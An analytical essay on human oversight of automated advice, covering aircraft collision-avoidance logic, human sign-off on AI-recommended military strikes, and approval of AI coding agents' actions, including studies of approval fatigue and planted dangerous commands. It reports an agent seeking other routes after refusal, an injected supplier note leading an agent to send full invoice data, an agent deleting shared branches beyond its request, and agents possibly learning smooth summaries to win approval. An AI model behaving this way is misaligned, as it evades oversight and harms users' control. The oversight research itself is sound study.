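For the version that recommends climbs and descents, Katz and colleagues describe a situation by the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until they are no longer horizontally separated. A collision has a very high cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one, which discourages unnecessary alerts. The cost of giving advisory *a* in situation *s* is:

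Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation *s* leads to situation *s′*, and the last term is the cost of the best advisory in *s′*. The sum covers every possible *s′*. A computer fills in the table backward in time, starting from the moment of a potential collision. In flight, ACAS X averages each advisory's cost over the situations the aircraft might be in, weighted by how likely they are, and chooses the advisory with the lowest average cost.

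Waiting is sometimes the best choice. If two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, an early advisory might send one of them the wrong way, so ACAS X may wait until it is clearer which will end up higher.

ACAS X also drops the fixed five-second delay. It treats the pilot's response time as random, with the same chance of a response in each second. If that chance were one in five, the average delay would be five seconds, but about a third of pilots would still not have responded after five seconds, and about a tenth after ten.

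In a European simulation study reported by EUROCONTROL, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also cut resolution advisories from 1,624 to 638 over 12 million simulated flight hours. Fewer unnecessary advisories might make pilots take the remaining ones more seriously, but a simulation cannot show that.

### What the safety studies assume

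Real collisions are too rare to measure how well TCAS works. Researchers instead simulate large numbers of encounters, with and without the system, using models based on radar recordings. They calculate a risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it

The European study put the risk ratio at 4.9% for TCAS II, a twentyfold reduction in risk. This figure covers only the logic that selects the advice, on the assumption that pilots follow it. If 40% of advisories had no effect, the risk ratio would be 0.6 × 4.9% + 0.4 × 100%, or about 43%, and the system would remove little more than half the risk. This rough estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a weak response still adds some vertical separation and the other crew may respond well. But it shows why EUROCONTROL calls pilots' responses the most important single factor in how well TCAS II performs.

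The studies' conclusions therefore depend on how the advice is followed, and may not hold if a different person or machine responds. Airbus's autopilot responds about as quickly as the standard pilot assumed in the simulations, and more consistently than real pilots, so the simulations may describe an automatic response better than a manual one. They don't show whether crews would notice if the autopilot flew the manoeuvre incorrectly, or whether they would disconnect it when they shouldn't.

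The calculations have to be redone when the response is much faster. The developers of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, assumed an automatic response within one second. A remote pilot typically takes five to ten seconds to respond to a first advisory, so results for the automatic version would not apply to a drone flown by hand.

The operating record cannot settle these questions either. The rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, according to Katz and colleagues, but air traffic control and training also improved over that period.

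### Why the usual worry about advice applies less here

In collision avoidance, people can make a system less safe by acting on their own judgment. Pilots are free to depart from TCAS advice. At Überlingen, that freedom let a crew override good advice, and in routine flying it allows weak responses.

TCAS II is unusual in several ways. Its task is narrow, since it chooses among a few vertical manoeuvres and serves one main purpose. The crew has at most about half a minute to respond, too little to work out an independent answer. Following an unnecessary advisory usually changes the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet, while ignoring a necessary one can kill hundreds of people. The rules for choosing advice have gone through decades of simulation, flight tests and monitoring.

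The advice also depends on coordination between the two aircraft. A pilot who thinks descending looks safer does not know that the other crew has been advised to descend. Even an excellent pilot can cause a collision by departing from a plan that the other crew is following. A doctor who rejects a recommended drug does not face this problem.

None of this shows that pilots would catch bad advice. TCAS II occasionally issues an advisory against an aircraft that isn't there, for instance after mistaking its own aircraft's transponder for another's. EUROCONTROL says pilots cannot recognise a false advisory at the time and should follow it. Engineers and regulators do much of the checking instead, by analysing recorded advisories and changing the design or the training.

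Good advice cannot make up for missing information either. In September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet flew towards each other at the same altitude over Brazil. Both had TCAS II, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. As a result, the Boeing's TCAS could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's TCAS went into standby. The aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died.

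## Human sign-off on machine-recommended military targets

Unlike an airline crew, which is supposed to obey a collision warning, a military commander is supposed to question a recommended target. The commander can always reject the recommendation, and under Directive 3000.09 a weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target. Whether the commander can tell a good recommendation from a bad one depends on what the software shows and how much time they have to review it.

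### From sensor data to a strike

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works, drawing on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents.

Suppose a rocket launcher is parked beside a farmhouse. The system combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it 179 data sources. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Other staff check the proposed target against further intelligence and the law, which forbids strikes whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The software also ranks the aircraft or weapons that could carry out the strike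 by factors such as distance, fuel and time to reach the target. Once a commander approves, a user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

| Step | What the approver can check | What the approver may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Whether the sources agree | Two reports that repeat the same original source, or a record that is out of date |
| Labelling the target | Whether the image looks like a launcher | A more dangerous launcher that the software missed |
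| Checking intelligence and law | The reasons that analysts and lawyers gave | A family in the farmhouse that no sensor detected |
| Choosing a weapon | Distance, timing and likely damage | A safer option that the software ranked low |
| Approving the strike | Whether the case as presented justifies it | Anything missing from the case |

An officer's ability to check a recommendation also depends on the kind of target. An officer can look for a launcher in a picture, but checking whether a man belongs to an armed group requires records of his calls, contacts and movements. These may be the same records the software used.

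### How volume changes the time for checking

Supporters of Maven argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the first director of the Pentagon project that produced the system, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 3% of their time analysing data and the rest gathering it. If software did all the gathering, analysts would have about 33 times as long for analysis. They could examine ten times as many targets and still spend three times as long on each.

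But the military can also use the time to strike more targets. CSIS reports that image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and an unnamed official credited large language models with a further fivefold increase. If commanders used all of that speedup to strike 50 times as many targets, analysts would have a third less time per target than they had before Maven. Cukor's percentages are rough, so the exact increase in strikes that would return time per target to its pre-Maven level is uncertain.

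Staff numbers have fallen too. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 may only have moved data between systems, so losing them would not necessarily weaken the checks, but fewer people now see a target before it reaches the commander. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but its figures measure speed and staffing, not how often the targets were wrong.

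### What is known about Maven in combat

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each approval may have taken longer than that, because several commanders can work at once and may have approved many of the targets before the war. By April 9 the total number of targets struck had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity.

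Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. He also said AI could reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds. His statement does not specify how long commanders spend on each target or how often they reject one. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that it was unclear exactly how the military was using the system.

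In the worst known error of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab on the first day, killing at least 165 people. The site had once been a military base, and experts quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) thought that out-of-date intelligence might explain the strike. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says it is unclear whether AI played any part. If an old record was the cause, a commander reading the target file would have found a consistent case for striking a base, and only a fresh look at the site would have exposed the mistake.

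Correct detections can also lead to deaths that an approver should have prevented. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third lost his arm. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven correctly detected the vehicle but could not identify the people inside, so the commander had to judge during the raid who they were.

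Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, also examined early American use of Maven in Somalia. The study found that civilian harm rose and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. Better comparisons would need records of which strikes used AI, and the military may not have them. In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved in strikes on Iraq in February 2024, although a senior official had boasted that AI helped identify the targets.

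### The dispute over Israel's systems

The most serious allegations about human approval of targets concern Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies people as suspected militants. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the Israeli military had marked tens of thousands of Gazans for assassination with little human oversight. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to examine the raw intelligence or check why the system had chosen someone. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

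The investigation also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Suppose it lists 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only the target's sex would catch those 20 errors and approve the other 80, no matter how long the check took.

The Israeli military replied that the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told SIGNAL Media that commanders could disregard the recommendations of Gospel, another Israeli targeting system. He described a team of experts who weigh the intelligence, risks, military benefit and legality of an attack. Abraham's source and Mimran could both be right, since they were talking about different systems and perhaps targets of different importance.

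The 20-second figure is in dispute. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, it attributes the way the military used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. The public evidence is mainly anonymous testimony on one side and general descriptions of procedure on the other. Neither establishes how long a typical review took, how often officers rejected a name, or how many people died because a name was wrong.

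If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came before any individual approval. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level adds both militants and innocent people to the list, and each later approver inherits that choice. Approvers also inherit limits on civilian deaths. The NZ Herald reported that, according to soldiers' testimony cited by the human rights group Breaking the Silence, the military accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. An officer who applied such a limit could approve a strike that killed 15 civilians without trusting the software too much.

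### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the losses partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

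The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's identification signal. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The crew could have held fire, and the investigators thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous to them because they believed a missile was coming at them. They also had little to check the classification against, because the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, had the correct altitude on their own consoles.

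### Experiments on who follows the machine

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to this kind of advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and a view of only some of the aircraft's features. In most of these rounds, an AI system or a human analyst suggested an answer after the participant's first one, and participants could then change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing.

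They also scored participants' background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from AI, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge. People with more background tended to report more trust in AI, so they did not simply dislike it.

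The result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and the 20%, 25% and 16% figures include cases where the advice was correct. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to want help. And three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a background scale that runs to 1, so the drop at the top of the scale is based on relatively few people.

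Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers changed to match it, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets had been much better at the task during practice (77% correct against 52%), but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as well tested rather than still in testing.

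The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that people are more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion is probably a misreading of the data. The cadets' percentage covers 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then be counted as rejecting the advice.

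Members of the Israeli military also seem wary of AI targeting advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. The experiments included 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians were at risk. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

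This counts against the view that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But it compares how willing they are to approve recommendations and doesn't measure how well they catch wrong targets. An officer may distrust AI in general and still have no way of knowing which recommendation is wrong. Using explanations to close the gap is an improvement only if the machine's advice deserves as much trust as a person's.

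In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops with a weapon or a harmless object, and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some videos carried labels that imitated AI output. The labels made no significant difference to their decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. The researchers had warned participants that the labels could be inaccurate, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Even so, the contrast with Lavender matters because the trainees could see the person and the object for themselves.

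Serving senior officers say they want a person involved. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in hypothetical military AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. They also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. These attitudes do not show how well the officers would review a target.

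None of these experiments reproduces a long shift spent approving recommendations. Participants in the aircraft studies judged 10 timed cases and the Australians judged 12 videos, too few to show how attention changes after a hundred recommendations.

### Does approval keep the decision human?

Defenders of current practice argue that a recommendation has no effect until a person accepts it. The commander may have information the software lacks, such as plans for a ceasefire or the position of an aid convoy, and remains responsible for the strike. In their view, target-finding software plays a similar role to an intelligence staff but works much faster.

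Critics reply that the power to refuse a strike is not enough. Witnesses made this point to Congress in September 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort oversight. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight help explain why a commander with full power over the strike can still know too little about the target. A commander who sees only the software's summary can check it for consistency but has no way to verify that it is true.

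The critics seem right about this, but much targeting without AI would also fail their standard. Commanders have long relied on summaries written by other people, who make mistakes. In September 2016, the year before the Pentagon founded the project that produced Maven, an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 members of friendly forces, according to Shabibi. If AI-aided targeting leads to fewer such errors, a slower process in which people do more of the searching could kill more people.

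To settle this, researchers would need error rates for both kinds of targeting, and none of the official statements or press investigations provides them. Even a lower error rate might not mean fewer wrong targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If people were wrong about 20% of their targets and the AI-aided process about 5%, wrong targets would still rise from 20 a year to more than 900. It is uncertain how many of those additional targets a real army would strike, or how much it would destroy without AI.

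Even with perfect accuracy, approving strikes individually does not limit how many are carried out. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky argues that AI removes this practical restraint. An officer can correctly approve 50 lawful strikes in a day without anyone deciding that 50 were necessary. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest presuming an AI-assisted strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that armies would have trouble agreeing on what counts as high-value, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

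## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

An officer approving a strike knows that the decision is serious. Someone supervising an AI agent may approve dozens of actions in an afternoon, nearly all of them harmless, and has to notice the rare harmful one. In a test with more than 1,000 people, participants stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

### How approval works

A programmer might ask an agent to find out why a payment system charges some customers twice. The agent reads the code and proposes a command that runs the system's tests. The software then pauses the agent and shows the command to the programmer, who can allow it once, allow all similar commands from then on, or refuse. If the programmer allows it, the command runs and the agent uses the result to choose its next step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that after a refusal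 the agent looks for another route to the same goal. A refusal therefore blocks one action but may not change what the agent does in the end.

In the approver role described earlier, the agent asks only about problems and risky actions, but agents in real products have asked far more often. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before running commands or changing files.

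Approval prompts usually display a command and leave the user to work out its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; a few involved both. These counts don't show how often approval fails, because people don't report uneventful sessions.

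Even a clear approval prompt can hide a problem that began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The user would need to know how the agent made the file to realize that they should refuse.

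### Anthropic's test with planted commands

The best evidence on whether people notice a dangerous command comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

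Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic published four of the counts below (143, 937, 800 and 6), and the rest can be calculated from them.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
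| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers stopped 13.6% and the check stopped 89%. If either could block a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person who reads every prompt would therefore improve on the check by only 0.6 percentage points.

The person adds so little partly because people tend to miss the same commands as the check. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the check's 116 misses instead of six. Some of the commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous.

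Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most of its subscribers. It also had a commercial reason to prefer this result, since users can get more work out of the product when they don't have to stop and approve actions. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an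 earlier test in which the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the result.

A more serious limit is that the testers weren't working on their own code. Unlike real users, they had nothing at stake and didn't know what the user meant. The check lacks that knowledge too. In the earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that staff examined, it had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. A real user might have caught some of these, but a tester on an unfamiliar project would have had little information to judge them by.

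Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This favours the automated check, but users chose which to use. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, it would look worse than it is. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of the harm.

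### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because if one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

After 50 prompts, testers refused about 5% of the planted, clearly dangerous commands, hardly more than the 3% of all commands that ordinary users refuse. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but it suggests that what a command would do had little influence on testers' decisions late in a session.

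Many users have stopped reviewing some or all commands. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written at least one rule letting certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against taking this behaviour as a sign of trust, because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. If a product gave an agent more freedom each time its user clicked "allow", the agent could gain freedom because the user was tired.

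People catch a far larger share of bad requests when those requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 60% of those seven. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, and reviewers with an ordinary prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe ones. The three studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to how common the bad requests were, but the pattern resembles findings from visual search research, where people give up sooner when targets are rare.

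### Reviewing the plan instead

People are much more likely to reject an agent's plan than a request to approve a single action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests.

Plan review probably works better. The payment agent's plan might be to find the duplicate charges, fix the code and refund the affected customers. A programmer who doesn't want any refunds yet can see the problem at once and object before the work starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval prompts in existing systems and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. A bare one-line command gives them the least, and it is the most common kind of prompt in real products.

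But users may reject a plan without having found an error in it, because they prefer a different approach or because reading the plan showed them that their original request was unclear. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, supports this explanation. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. They would probably reject more plans than commands even if both were equally safe, because plans concern the decisions they want to make themselves.

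A sound plan can also lead to a harmful action. The research institute Data & Society (2026) calls this the "goal-plan-execution gap", because an agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it carries the plan out. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. A plan to "delete old branches" would have looked fine, but the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, and the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

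Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversaw agents in at least four ways, one of which was planning with the agent. Drawing on those interviews, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that developers may treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Someone who has studied the plan may then check the actions less carefully.

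Letting users review an agent's plan does not prevent all errors. In a small study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used a web-browsing agent that let them edit its plan and asked for approval before irreversible actions. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The study had no comparison group without plan review, so the review may have prevented other mistakes.

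Better plans might also reduce the number of dangerous actions an agent attempts, even if people get no better at spotting them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants and found that the strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions. The 39% figure doesn't show whether people catch more dangerous actions when they review plans. To test that, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a command for others.

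### How experienced users supervise agents

With experience, people approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Meanwhile, the share of turns (the work an agent does between consecutive user messages) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

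Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It also offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the default settings push new users towards approval. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a harmful action. Anthropic used its own model to classify interruptions and found that about a third provided missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Each user message sets off about ten actions on average, so a harmful command may already have run by the time somebody interrupts.

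### Checking carefully and still missing the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that most people did look for errors, but often checked the wrong things. This differs from approval fatigue, in which people miss errors because they stop looking.

The experiment had 36 participants with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

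In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The error would show up if someone entered a charge and an equal refund, since the balance should be zero, but not if they reran the supplied example.

The researchers recorded usable results for 71 tasks with a hidden defect and traced how far participants got:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
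|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other means, for a total of 28, or 39%. The most common failure was checking something irrelevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In another five, they had evidence of the defect but misread it, much like the students in Berlin who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

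Participants rarely realised they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore couldn't rely on reviewers to say when they needed help. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time would have gone into fixing the defect.

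These participants reviewed finished work, so they had more to examine than a permission prompt provides. They could run the code, test it and question the agent. A user looking at one proposed command usually has to judge it before seeing any result.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", through approval fatigue in the short term and, as Bainbridge warned, through loss of skill in the long term. Training could make the problem worse if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the next agent may learn to write smooth, confident summaries whether or not its actions are sound.

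The claim about attention has the most support, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer commands in longer sessions. But someone who is careless by the 50th prompt may be alert again the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues support the claim of a lasting loss of skill mainly with evidence from other activities, such as the colonoscopy study, research on people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts. None of this evidence measures whether people catch fewer of an agent's dangerous actions after months of overseeing it.

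Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. So if working with agents erodes programming skill, it will probably weaken oversight too. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no worse than those with less, so there was no sign that using agents had already eroded their skill. But with only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed such an effect.

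Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a potential problem but don't document a case of it. Their broader argument is plausible, particularly for people who never learn to do the work themselves, but so far it is a prediction about AI agents based mostly on experience with other kinds of automation.

### Making approval more effective

The most direct remedy is to give people better information. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, split into four groups of 20. Each group saw a different kind of prompt, and each volunteer judged six unsafe and six harmless requests.

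| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

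According to the summary of the invoice request, the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether that broke the user's instructions.

More information seems to have helped reviewers a lot, although they also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. It is unclear whether the summary helped more than the log. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The experiment also used correct summaries, whereas the software that would have to produce them detected only 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

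Reading 100 prompts at 33 seconds each would also take 55 minutes, and an experiment with 12 decisions can't show whether anyone would still be reading by the hundredth. Better displays don't always make people more accurate. One designed by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues helped 12 participants find errors faster, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

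Another remedy is to ask only about important actions. For one group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that exceeded the user's request. These participants blocked about 54% of the seven, compared with about 60% for participants who were asked about all 18 actions. Fewer prompts saved effort but did not make people more discerning. The study took only about 11 minutes, though, so even the group with 18 prompts had little time to get tired. The main benefit of asking less often should appear after hours of work, which Yan did not test.

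The number of prompts could fall much further if agents asked only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API were irreversible, which would mean about one prompt for every 125 actions. The estimate came from an AI model that often lacked information about the wider system. This rule would also let the invoice agent build its file without asking, so the prompt to approve sending the file would still need to show where it came from. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

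Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people record their own judgment before they see the machine's output. This makes sense for a diagnosis, where a doctor can form an independent view, but it is harder to apply to an agent's commands because few users have an opinion about which command should come next. Users can still set limits on the agent in advance.

Yan asked 35 people to set limits in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, mainly because they put off most decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent did ask about an action that went beyond the request, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The 16 "never" rules automatically blocked all 31 of the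 excessive actions they covered. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even so, judging in advance seems to help only if people are willing to rule something out.

Planted test cases, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, can measure whether approval is working. An employer occasionally inserts a fake dangerous command and sees whether the reviewer refuses it. Anthropic's study did this once per person, which was enough to measure the group but reveals very little about any individual. A reviewer who catches half of all dangerous commands could, by chance, catch anywhere from 6 to 14 of 20 planted ones. At one a day, those 20 tests would take about a month of workdays and give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's catch rate.

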